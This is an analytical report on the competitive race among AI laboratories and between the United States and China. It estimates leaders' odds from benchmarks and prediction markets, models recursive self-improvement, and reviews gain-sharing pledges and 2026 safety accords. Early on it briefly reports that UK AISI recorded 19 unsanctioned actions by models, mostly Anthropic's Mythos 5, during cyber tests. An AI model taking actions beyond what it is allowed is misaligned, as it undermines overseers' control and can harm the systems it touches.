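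At a rate of progress of 14 ECI points a year, an 11-day pause sets a laboratory back 0.4 points and a two-week pause sets it back 0.5. Delays this short can change the ranking of laboratories that are within a point of each other, but they barely affect an American lead of several months over China.

Dangerous abilities are likely to appear first in the strongest models, so the leader may have to pause more often than its rivals. Other labs face this problem as well as OpenAI. UK AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by models during cyber tests, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

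### How a short lead could become a large one

Past changes of leader may be a poor guide to the future if AI takes over AI research. The laboratory with the best model would also have the best automated researchers, and could use them to build its next model sooner. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* claims that the major American laboratories have already begun automating much of their research and engineering. It predicts that each laboratory's effective workforce will grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands.

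If capability doubles every D months, a leader who is L months ahead is 2^(L/D) times as capable as the follower. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts the recent doubling time at about four months, measured by the length of task a model can complete.

| Doubling time | 3-month lead | 6-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.7 times | 2.8 times |
| 2 months | 2.8 times | 8 times |
| 1 month | 8 times | 64 times |

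(The shorter doubling times are illustrative.)

If capability doubles every month, a follower three months behind has a model one-eighth as capable as the leader's, but it still reaches the leader's present level in three months. If the leader's doubling time drops from four months to one, and the follower's does the same three months later, the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's rises from 1.7 to 8 over those three months and then stays at 8.

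Whether the larger ratio decides the race depends on what the leader can do in three months that its rival cannot undo. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that small differences in technical skill could turn into large differences in power over the world.

### When leads grow and when they fade

For a lead in capability to keep growing, each gain must speed up the next by more than research gets harder. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, expresses this as a reproduction number:

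R = χa / σ

Here a is how strongly an improvement in AI's research ability raises the productivity of later research, χ is the fraction of that benefit that survives testing, training and deployment, and σ is the rate at which progress gets harder. A small advantage grows over successive development cycles when R is above 1 and fades when R is below 1.

In the fastest case Burtsev's model allows, each cycle multiplies a lead by R. After ten cycles, a one-point lead grows to 6.2 points if R is 1.2 and shrinks to 0.1 points if R is 0.8. If, for illustration, a cycle takes six months, a lead with R at 1.2 needs at least 23 months to double, so crossing the threshold need not settle the race quickly.

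R may not stay above 1 either. In Burtsev's model, there is a limit to what researchers can achieve with one set of methods, and progress gets harder as they approach it. R eventually falls back below 1 and stays there until a new discovery moves the limit.

A laboratory's lead in capability can grow while its rival's lag in months stays the same. Two isolated laboratories that follow the same path stay the same number of months apart at any value of R. When R is above 1, both speed up as they go, but the leader reaches the faster part of the path first, so its lead in capability grows. The lag in months grows only if the leader gains something that its rival does not get later, such as extra chips bought with higher revenue.

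Imitation can close the gap between laboratories even while the whole field accelerates. Suppose each of two laboratories passes 0.7 of any gain on to its own next cycle and 0.4 to its rival's. The reproduction number is then 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1 for their combined progress, which accelerates, and 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3 for the difference between them, which shrinks. These figures are illustrative, and the arithmetic is this report's own, based on Burtsev's equations.

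In Burtsev's simulations, too, closed laboratories diverge, while open ones share enough to accelerate together even though none could do so alone. A laboratory that keeps its best model to itself, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, makes the closed case more likely.

### How strong the feedback is now

Anthropic's index measures the share of its AI research that Claude "leads", meaning that Claude does the work under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, although Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The index doesn't measure speed. Even if Claude did that 26% instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast.

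In September OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". As OpenAI defines it, this system carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but people still direct it and choose what to study.

*RSI Is the New AGI* reports that Claude writes 80% of Anthropic's code and that code output per person has risen eightfold. More code does not necessarily mean faster progress, however, and Anthropic has found no sustained doubling of its pace. In the system card for Mythos Preview, it attributed the gains it could identify to human research. Staff had at first credited the model with several major research contributions, but these claims did not hold up when Anthropic examined them.

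Tests on a narrower problem support the same conclusion. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public effort to train a small language model as fast as possible, 82 improvements had together made training 33 times faster. The Decoder reported that METR let six AI models spend up to $10,000 each trying to improve on a recent record, and that they made only small contributions. The models started from code that people had already optimised heavily, which made further gains hard to find.

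Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the whole feedback loop. They ask whether AI progress would keep speeding up if the number of researchers, the amount of compute and other outside inputs stopped growing. Their condition for this "self-sustaining acceleration" is that the product of three quantities exceeds 1:

return to research × rise in research effort per ECI point × ECI points from better algorithms

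They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate the third quantity at 6.5, so tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about 7 ECI points. The condition then holds if one more ECI point raises research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

They estimate that the actual rise is 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear benefit for engineers' productivity. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold productivity gain from using Claude, which works out to 9% per point when compounded over 16 points. Reaching the threshold would have taken about a twelvefold gain over the same 16 points.

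Cunningham and colleagues call this calibration very rough, and other plausible inputs change the answer:

| Assumption | Rise needed per ECI point | Estimated rise per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| Central case | 15% | 9% |
| Algorithms improve tenfold a year, not threefold | 7% | 9% |
| The whole fourfold gain came in the last 8 of the 16 points | 15% | 17% |
| Staff gained twofold, not fourfold | 15% | 4% |
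| Staff time is only a third of research effort | 15% | 3% |

(Own arithmetic, except the central case. Each row changes one assumption.)

The twofold gain is the top of the range in METR's survey of technical workers, and the tenfold figure comes from one of the studies that Cunningham and colleagues review. They consider the fourfold gain very likely too high, which makes the lower estimates more plausible. They also expect the effect of each point to increase as models improve, so an average over the past 16 points may understate the effect of the next one. In a note on the paper, METR (2026) reports that two of its authors cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

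### What could keep rivals close

Automated researchers still need chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. A laboratory with ten times as many AI researchers might therefore spend much of its time waiting for results.

Better algorithms may also need larger training runs before they help. In an extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues describe, capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing until the laboratory gets more compute. Since the top three American laboratories have similar amounts of compute, they would reach that limit at similar levels of capability.

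Local opposition may also slow the supply of compute. It led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

AI may speed up some kinds of research much more than others. If two necessary steps in training cost the same and AI makes one of them free, the total cost only halves. Cunningham and colleagues expect the fastest gains in work that is easy to check, such as software and mathematics. A laboratory could therefore take a large lead on benchmarks in those fields without gaining an equal lead in the rest of the economy.

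Imitation and leaks can also help rivals keep up. OpenAI now isolates its research systems and encrypts saved versions of its models, which should make theft harder, but employees can still take what they know to a rival.

Rivals are also automating their research. With Astra, OpenAI for the first time gave other models a significant role in supervising training, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Anthropic reported its 26% figure the same month. If the two companies speed up within weeks of each other, a safety pause or a better idea can still change which one leads.

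Compute could also favour the leader, because a more capable model earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and so for better models. Cunningham and colleagues say individual companies already benefit from this loop. The loop is the most plausible way for the leader's advantage to grow when measured in months, and not just in capability.

### Signs that a leader is pulling away

Fast progress alone would not show that one laboratory is escaping the others. Burtsev points out that heavy spending can produce it without self-amplification, and that self-amplification can begin too slowly for anyone to notice. More specific evidence would include:

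- The second-placed laboratory falls further behind in months over several releases. A wider gap in points is not enough, because it can also appear when both laboratories speed up.
- In controlled trials, each new ECI point raises research output by more than the last, and the rise passes roughly 15%.
- Progress speeds up while staff and compute stay the same.
- One laboratory keeps its strongest models internal for longer, and beats its rivals by a larger margin each time it releases one.
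- Rivals that automate as much of their research, with similar compute, still cannot close the gap.

The first sign had not appeared by autumn 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic were still taking the ECI record from each other. Checking most of the others requires data that only the laboratories have. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between people and compute, and what share of technical advances comes from AI.

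## How to turn the evidence into odds for each pair of rivals

Without the laboratories' private data, negotiators have to estimate the odds from public evidence. They need p, the favourite's chance of being ahead when the parties divide the gains, because the insurance gain in the illustrative race for a prize of 100 is 200p(1 − p). Here, the leader is the developer or state with the best released model on a stated date. (The estimates of p are own judgements, and calculations are own arithmetic unless a source is named.)

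### A procedure in six steps

1. Name the rivals. A bargain between laboratories needs different odds from one between states, and nationality can be unclear. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind's models under both the United States and the United Kingdom.
2. Fix what counts as leading, and on what date.
3. Start from a base rate: how often did past leaders still lead after the same length of time?
4. Adjust for structural evidence, such as compute or export controls, that could make the future differ from the past.
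5. Compare the result with outside forecasts, after reading the rules that decide whether each forecast came true.
6. State a range, and put both ends of it into the formula.

The adjustment in step 4 is easiest with odds. A base rate of 59% means odds of 1.44 to 1. Suppose a piece of evidence is twice as likely to appear when the leader will stay ahead as when the leader will fall behind. The odds then double to 2.88 to 1, a probability of 74%, and the insurance gain falls from 48 to 38.

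### Who leads depends on the ranking

Six rankings from November 2026 put three different companies first. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology. *AI 大模型周榜* (IT之家, 2026) reported Arena's rankings for 16–22 November. *最新AI模型排名出爐 Gemini力壓GPT登頂 DeepSeek跌出三甲* (HK01, 2026) reported results from SuperCLUE, a Chinese test suite.

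| Ranking | Leader | Best Chinese model |
|---|---|---|
| Arena, text | Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, 1,527 | Kimi K3, 1,488 (22nd) |
| Arena, front-end code | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 1,824 | Qwen4 Max, 1,751 (9th) |
| ECI | Claude Fable 5.2, 174 (at release) | |
| Artificial Analysis | Claude Fable 5.2, 65 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 47 |
| GDPx | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | |
| SuperCLUE | Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 73.6 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 61.5 |

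The date matters almost as much. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all released new flagships between 9 and 18 November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Gemini 4 Carbon had taken first place on Artificial Analysis' index on 28 October, a day after the new version of the index came out, but it led on only four of the nine component tests.

Governments may want to lead at different things. JPMorganChase says the United States is concentrating on the most capable models, while China is increasingly concentrating on using AI at scale. A treaty that divided the gains by benchmark score would fit the American goal better than the Chinese one.

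### What outside forecasters expect

A prediction market sells contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 67 cents implies a chance of about 67%. Several markets cover which company will have the best model at the end of 2026, as judged by Arena's ranking. In June, traders in Polymarket's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?* made Anthropic the clear favourite. Orrery's *Will xAI have the best AI model at the end of December* gives July prices for rival companies, and Lance!'s *Mercado de previsão sobre quem vai dominar a IA em 2026* (2026) reports August prices from Kalshi, another market.

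Polymarket's *Which companies will have a #1 AI model by December 31?* sets an easier condition, that a company reach first place at any time before the deadline. Kalshi also has a coding market, which it settles by LiveBench's average coding score. 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026) compared that market's prices with the estimates of a panel of eight, which put OpenAI narrowly ahead. FutureSearch's earlier forecast, *Which AI company will have the best coding model at the end*, favoured Anthropic, though OpenAI then held the top two places on LiveBench's coding average.

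Fewer forecasts cover China. Sentinel, a team of forecasters, estimated the chance that a Chinese model would score at least 160 on the ECI by March 2027. The question *Will there be a frontier Chinese AI model before 2027?* on the forecasting site Metaculus has already resolved.

| Forecast | Question | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Polymarket, 16 May 2026 | First on Arena at any time by 31 December | Google 77%, OpenAI 41%, ByteDance 15%, Mistral 8% |
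| Polymarket, 14 June | First on Arena at the end of 2026 | Anthropic 67%, Google 15%, OpenAI 11%, DeepSeek 1% |
| Orrery, 29 July | Best model at the end of December | Google 12%, OpenAI 9%, xAI 3%, DeepSeek 2% |
| Kalshi, 14 August (Lance!) | First on Arena on 31 December | Anthropic 66%, OpenAI 15%, xAI 9% |
| Kalshi, 27 August (商傳媒) | Best LiveBench coding average on 31 December | Anthropic about 60% |
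| Panel of eight, 27 August (商傳媒) | The same | OpenAI 37%, Anthropic 35%, unlisted company 9.5% |
| FutureSearch, before August | Best coding model at the end of 2026 | Anthropic 44%, OpenAI 39% |
| Sentinel, after Fable 5's release | Chinese model at 160 on the ECI by March 2027 | 73% (range 65–80%) |
| Metaculus | "Frontier" Chinese model before 2027 | 81%, resolved Yes |

Sentinel's forecast is compatible with a long American lead. GPT-5.5 Pro passed 160 points in April 2026, so a Chinese model that reached that score in March 2027 would be about 11 months behind.

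Some prices mean little because hardly anyone was trading. Polymarket's end-of-year market had attracted less than $12,000 by mid-June, compared with $8.7 million on Kalshi by mid-August. In the May market, Alibaba was priced at a 9% chance of reaching first place, although nobody had traded its contract. Treating that market's seven Chinese companies as independent gives a 52% chance that at least one would lead Arena during the year. That is hard to believe, since DeepSeek and ByteDance were priced at 1% each in the June market.

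### How earlier forecasts turned out

Polymarket also runs a monthly version of the Arena market. DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November’s best AI model* (2026) lists Google as the winner from August 2025 to January 2026, Anthropic from February to September, and Google again in October. OpenAI won none of these months, though it led the ECI on about 70% of days in the year to September.

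By late November Google held the top three places on Arena's text ranking, and traders gave it a 97% chance of winning that month too. The end-of-year contracts have yet to settle, but the two-thirds chance that traders gave Anthropic in August now looks too high. They gave Google a 12–15% chance in the summer. In a well-calibrated market, outcomes with those odds should happen about one time in seven, so a single Google win would not discredit the market.

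Metaculus's 37 forecasters correctly predicted a "frontier" Chinese model, but "frontier" cannot have meant first place on the ECI, which no Chinese model has ever led. State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* includes a bolder prediction, that a Chinese laboratory would overtake American ones on "a major leaderboard", and still treated it as unresolved in July 2026. Kimi K3 topped Arena's ranking for web-page code that month, so whether the prediction has come true depends on which leaderboards count as major.

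In April, Sentinel's forecasters expected, on average, that an open model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos would arrive in mid-December 2026, with a 90% range from May 2026 to May 2028. That date may prove about right. In October, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model was as good at hacking as the top closed models of six to seven months earlier. Mythos Preview first reached outside users in that period, but the comparison doesn't prove that an open model had matched it.

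Officials' estimates are harder to check because officials seldom say how to test them. David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, put the American lead in models at "maybe three to six months" in Fox Business' *China closes gap in AI model development*. 80,000 Hours quotes him as saying six to nine months. He did not say which models he was comparing. Finke uses Epoch AI's average of about seven months and notes that states' incentives to sign an agreement may depend heavily on the size of the gap.

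### The leading laboratory against the field

The base rate for a laboratory is 59%, the share of days on which the company leading the ECI also led a year later. The lead on Arena has been less stable. The winner of Polymarket's monthly market won again the next month in 12 of 14 cases, but six months later in only two of nine. Only three months have a result a year later, and the same company won again in one of them.

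The strongest reason to raise the estimate is Fable 5.2's score. Epoch AI gave it 174 points, eight more than GPT-6 Astra had at release, a difference equal to nearly seven months of progress at the usual rate. Part of that difference may come from revised scores, since Epoch AI had meanwhile raised Fable 5.1 from 164 to 166. If Anthropic could repeat such a jump, the past record would understate its chances.

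But other evidence suggests that the leading laboratories are closely matched. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra eight days after Fable 5.2, and Hong's team placed both models at the top of the ECI. In October Google was closer to the frontier than at any time since February. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had similar amounts of compute at the end of 2025.

Combining such evidence requires judging what matters most. FutureSearch's *Top Frontier AI Labs and Models in 2026*, published early that year, ranked five companies on models, data, compute, talent and automated research. Google had the best average rank, 2.0, ahead of Anthropic at 2.6 and OpenAI at 2.8. The forecaster still picked Anthropic to lead at the end of the year because he gave more weight to talent and automated research. In November, Google led some rankings and Anthropic led others.

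Markets gave the favourite about a two-thirds chance with four to seven months left, and a forecast for a whole year should be less confident. A reasonable range is therefore 0.40 to 0.70, with 0.59 still a fair single figure. The insurance gain is 48 at 0.59 and at least 42 across the range, so more precise odds would barely change the case for a bargain.

The formula treats all the leader's competitors as one opponent. If each laboratory signs separately, the insurance gain is 100 × (1 − the sum of the squared probabilities). For chances of 50%, 25% and 25%, the gain is 62.5, compared with 50 if the two weaker laboratories count as one. The two-party figures therefore understate the insurance gain from a bargain among several laboratories.

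### The United States against China

No Chinese model has taken the ECI record since the series began with GPT-4, about 3.7 years ago, but this doesn't show that the chance of a Chinese lead is zero. Even if Chinese models took the record at random about once every 15 months on average, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none do so in that time.

Laplace's rule of succession is a standard way to estimate the chance of something that has not yet happened. It starts by treating every possible rate as equally likely. After 44 months without a change of leader, it gives a 21% chance of at least one change in the next 12 months. This is an upper estimate of China's chance of leading in a year's time, because China could take the lead and lose it again within a few weeks.

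The rule also ignores the size of the gap. Kimi K3, the best Chinese model in Epoch AI's September scores, had 157.3 points. Even if revisions and newer Chinese models add a few points, Fable 5.2 is probably at least ten points ahead. SuperCLUE, a Chinese evaluator, also puts Google and OpenAI well ahead of Moonshot, which somewhat eases the worry that American evaluators favour American models. But on Arena's text ranking, the American lead is only 39 points, the same as in March.

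China's access to chips got worse in November. After halting sales to China, Nvidia stopped shipping AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). The same site cites a Bloomberg report that at least two Chinese data centres had installed Blackwell chips that the United States had not approved for export, so some restricted chips are getting past the controls.

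Chinese developers are also learning to manage without American chips. In November 2024, 22 forecasters in Metaculus' *If at least one frontier AI model has been trained by a* gave a 54% chance that a Chinese company would train a frontier model mainly on Chinese chips before 2027. Gul reports that the food-delivery company Meituan trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips. Within weeks, it was one of the three most-used models on OpenRouter, though that is better evidence of its price and usefulness than of whether it could lead.

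Taken together, this evidence supports a p of about 0.95 for an American lead at the end of 2027, with a range from 0.90 to 0.98. The insurance gain would be about 10, or between 4 and 18 across that range of p.

The odds are less lopsided for a later date. If the United States had a 5% chance each year of losing the lead for good, its chance of still leading after three years would be 0.95³, or about 0.86. A crisis over Taiwan, a change in export policy or faster progress in Chinese chipmaking could lower that chance, while automated research could make the American lead harder to overturn. For around 2030, a reasonable central estimate is 0.85, with a range of 0.70 to 0.95. The insurance gain would then be about 26, with a range of 10 to 42.

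### States that do not expect to lead

The best European models are far behind. Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral, scored 38 on the Artificial Analysis index when the leader had 58. Stanford HAI counted three notable models released in Europe in 2024, compared with 15 in China and 40 in the United States, according to Fox Business. In June 2026, Polymarket traders put Mistral's chance of leading at the end of the year below 1%.

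Polymarket's May market listed 14 companies that might reach first place. Only Mistral was from outside the United States and China, so none came from the Gulf states, India, Japan or South Korea. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, which leaves about 18% for all other countries.

Some of these states have no real prospect of leading but could ask for a share in return for something the leaders want. South Korean companies make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, and Japan and the Netherlands supply advanced chipmaking equipment. The Gulf states have money and energy for data centres, but their access to the best chips depends on the US government. India offers a large market and many software engineers.

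A state with money could acquire hardware quickly. Finke considers a country that is far behind, does not sign an agreement, and then buys enough chips to match the signatories. He notes that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre took around four months, though the quickest planned gigawatt site would take 12 months. But hardware does not guarantee a leading model. FutureSearch points out that Meta's heavy spending did not make Llama 4 one.

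For any one of these states, the chance that somebody else leads at the end of 2027 is at least 0.99. At 0.99 the insurance gain is about 2, and the state would accept as little as 0.01 of the prize of 100. By 2030 that chance might be 0.97 for a well-funded state or a European joint project, with a gain of about 6. These states have strong reason to want the gains shared, but uncertainty about who will lead gives them almost no bargaining power.

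| Case | Date | p | Insurance gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading laboratory against the field | One year ahead | 0.59 (0.40–0.70) | 48 (42–50) |
| United States against China | End of 2027 | 0.95 (0.90–0.98) | about 10 (4–18) |
| United States against China | Around 2030 | 0.85 (0.70–0.95) | about 26 (10–42) |
| Whoever leads against one other state | End of 2027 | 0.99 or more | 2 or less |

(Illustrative figures. The gains assume the square-root satisfaction of the worked example and a loser who gets nothing.)

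### Errors that distort the odds

The most common mistake is to treat today's leader as the eventual winner. A 39-point lead on Arena or an eight-point lead on the ECI describes existing models, while p is about models the rivals have yet to build. An estimate for the end of 2027 also cannot serve as an estimate for superintelligence, which may come later or depend on models that no laboratory releases.

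Agreement between benchmarks can create false confidence. If two rankings each seem to double the odds in favour of a leader that starts at 59%, the leader's probability rises to 85%, provided the rankings are independent. If the second mostly repeats the first because it uses similar tests, the probability should stay close to the 74% that the first ranking gives alone. Rankings also sometimes disagree. SPAR (2026), an AI safety research programme, found that the measured gap between the United States and China varied almost fivefold depending on the metric.

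Forecasters also overlook some competitors. Kalshi's monthly markets name individual models, and in July, September and October 2026 none of the listed models won. In August, a model that the American company Abacus.AI had made by further training Kimi K3 placed fifth on LiveBench's coding ranking. Kalshi's coding market had no contract for Abacus.AI, and under its rules every contract would have paid nothing if the company had won.

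Mergers can change the odds without any change in technology. With Polymarket's June figures, the insurance gain among the separate companies is about 52. If Google had bought Anthropic, their combined chance would have been 82% and the gain would have fallen to about 31. A government that nationalised its laboratories would end the race between them, leaving only the race between states.

Using a single p also assumes that the rivals agree on it. If Washington puts its chance of leading at 95%, it wants at least 90.25 of the prize, which leaves at most 9.75 for Beijing. Beijing will accept that only if it rates its own chance below about 31%. If it rates its chance at 30% rather than 5%, the insurance gain shrinks from 9.5 to 0.75, and at 32% no deal is possible. Chinese officials who expect domestic chips to catch up, or who judge the race by how widely a country uses AI, could easily rate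 China's chance above 31%.

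## Whether governments and laboratories act as if the winner were unknown

An outside estimate that the United States has a 95% chance of leading at the end of 2027 does not settle whether Washington and Beijing could strike a bargain. That depends on what the two governments believe, and neither publishes its odds. Their statements and conduct give some clues. (Here, the winner is whoever leads when the parties divide the gains. Calculations are own arithmetic unless a source is named.)

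What governments and laboratories do is usually better evidence of their beliefs than what they say, because officials also speak to reassure voters and investors. American export controls on chips suggest that the US government thinks it has a lead and could lose it. A government certain of either victory or defeat would have little reason to give up chip sales to slow its rival.

### What Washington and Beijing say

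President Trump told the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 that the United States was "proud to be the world leader in superintelligence", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). His administration now calls AI "super intelligence", or SI. He added that the country was leading "by a lot". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who runs much of the government's China policy, said the next day that the United States was "obviously" ahead and "must stay ahead", as Frudd (2026) reported in *Bessent*. Bessent was claiming a lead in today's models while conceding that the United States could lose it.

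The official case for winning is partly about power. The White House called the race a national security and economic imperative in *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, according to GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance*. In notes on the plan, the blogger Chiang quotes its aim of "unquestioned and unchallenged" dominance. Bessent gives a more defensive reason. He says attackers are using "dangerous" Chinese models, and that the best protection is for American laboratories to keep their lead, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

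After returning from Shenzhen, Trump told reporters "Whoever wins SI wins", a new version of his slogan about the race, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

Trump's cabinet disagrees about how to stay ahead. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has favoured selling American chips to China, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has been more hawkish, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Trump said he wanted China to get only "older chips", but that if America refused to sell, the Chinese would "make them themselves".

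Chinese leaders say much less about who is ahead. At a conference in Shanghai in July, President Xi Jinping said AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country". He urged countries to use open-source AI, offered to help developing countries build their own capabilities, and warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices". He later proposed an open-source community for BRICS, a group of large emerging economies.

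China's national AI plan of 2017 set the goal of becoming the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The government's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 aims to spread AI through most of the economy by the same year. This wide use of AI would benefit China a good deal even if the best model were American, so Beijing has less reason to fear losing the race or to seek a share of the winner's gains.

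Xi's appeals to share AI would make sense if China thinks it is behind, since the weaker party has more to gain from common access. They could also help Chinese companies that give away their models' weights and want customers abroad. Xi is offering help to poorer countries, but he has not publicly offered Washington a share of what China would gain by winning, or asked for a share of what America would gain.

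Cui Fan, a trade economist in Beijing, told Global Times that Washington seems to want to manage risks jointly with China while keeping its own technological advantage. Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper, but Bessent's account is much the same. He said keeping humans in charge of military AI had "nothing to do with competition".

### Promises made when the leader was less clear

In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, and to start assisting it. OpenAI defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

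OpenAI had no commercial model at the time and could easily imagine coming second, so the promise required little sacrifice. It was also mainly about safety. OpenAI would have given up the race without gaining any right to the winner's profits. Under the charter, OpenAI itself would decide whether a rival was close enough, careful enough and well-intentioned enough to deserve its help.

OpenAI's 2025 restructuring did not cancel this promise, but the promise has had little visible effect on the company's behaviour. Eight days after Anthropic took the ECI record in November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI could argue that Anthropic has not met the condition, or that the condition no longer applies because OpenAI has already reached AGI itself. It had introduced GPT-6 Astra in September with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". No outside body is responsible for deciding which reading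 is correct.

OpenAI's second promise, a cap on investors' returns, came closer to sharing the gains from leading in AI. When OpenAI set up a company to raise money in 2019, it limited the first investors' returns to 100 times their investment. Anything above that would go to OpenAI's nonprofit parent, whose mission is to benefit humanity.

OpenAI abandoned the cap in its restructuring of October 2025. Investors now hold ordinary shares, and the nonprofit received about 26% of the company, with a right to more shares if the price rises enough. To see what changed, suppose that everyone with a capped claim could receive at most 100 in total (an illustrative figure):

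| Total value to distribute | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Nonprofit's part with 26% of the shares |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 26 |
| 135 | 35 | 35 |
| 1,000 | 900 | 260 |

The nonprofit does better under the new arrangement if OpenAI is moderately successful, but much worse if OpenAI wins almost everything. Under the old cap, OpenAI would have shared the most in that second case, which is the one a bargain over advanced AI is meant to cover. The table ignores the right to extra shares and any later dilution.

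Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, explained the change in a letter to staff in May 2025. He wrote that the cap had made sense when one AGI effort looked likely to dominate, but not in a world with many great AGI companies. Under the insurance argument, having many contenders is a reason to keep the cap, because a promise to share the prize is most useful to rivals while several of them could still win it. But a cap that only OpenAI had accepted let its rivals offer investors better terms, which a cap on every laboratory would not have done.

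In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues proposed a binding contract that every AI laboratory could sign, promising to give away part of its profits if they ever became enormous relative to the world economy. In one illustrative schedule, a laboratory would give away nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% of the part between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of the part between 1% and 10%, and 50% of anything above that.

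With world output at $110 trillion, a company earning $200 billion would owe about $0.9 billion, and one earning $5.5 trillion would owe about $890 billion, or 16% of its profits. O'Keefe and colleagues thought companies might sign because such large profits were unlikely, so the promise would cost little in expectation and earn goodwill from staff, governments and the public.

No leading laboratory has announced signing such a clause. Even if they all signed, this schedule might do little to make the race safer. In the earlier example from Bova and colleagues, the winner had to pledge about 87% of the prize before full caution became viable, but the schedule's highest rate is 50%.

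The nearest thing Anthropic has to a windfall clause is a personal pledge by its co-founders. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2026 that all of them had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. The sums could be large, but the pledge binds the founders and not the company, and it gives rival laboratories and foreign governments no claim to the money.

### What the laboratories agreed to in 2026

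Several public commitments followed in the autumn of 2026, and none of them divides the gains from AI between rivals.

| Date | Step | Parties | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 September | Amodei's essay, and the replies | Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta | Limits risk, if the companies keep their word |
| 25 September | Dialogue and incident channel | United States, China | Opens a channel |
| 29 September | White House accord | Six American companies | Limits risk, voluntarily |
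| 19 November | Understanding on military AI | United States, China | Limits risk, without a written text |
| 20 November | "Joint guardrails" | United States, China | Announces an intention |

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside the laboratories, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the first, which it could do without anyone else's consent. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and said OpenAI would match that commitment, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right", according to the Indian news agency ANI.

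Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed. He implied that the industry did not need to slow down together and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns, ETV Bharat reported in September. His chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, sounded more alarmed in an essay of 22 November. Wang wrote that researchers would have to depart from the "default path" for people to stay in control, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

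These replies are weak evidence of who expected to win. A general slowdown might give a company that was behind time to catch up, but xAI and Meta were both behind and their chief executives took opposite sides. Anthropic and OpenAI had each held the ECI record that month, and both supported pacing, as one would expect of close rivals that want to be more careful but are afraid to do it alone.

Evaluators inside the laboratories would also learn which company had the strongest unreleased model. Rivals would still not know who was ahead unless the evaluators' reports let them work it out. In that case, the evaluators would make the race safer but might also reveal a likely winner, which would then want better terms in any agreement.

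On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, signed a one-page White House accord with Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the agreement as voluntary. Each company is supposed to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor, and make a committee of independent directors responsible for the whole system.

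The heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended the meeting but did not sign the accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Zuckerberg, who signed it, called it a starting point for industry-wide standards.

Trump called the accord "almost like a constitution". It resembles one in that it applies the same duties to every signatory, whoever turns out to be ahead, as Brennan and Buchanan would expect of a constitutional rule. But nobody can enforce the accord in court, so unlike a constitution it does not bind signatories who later regret it. It allows that its measures may one day become law.

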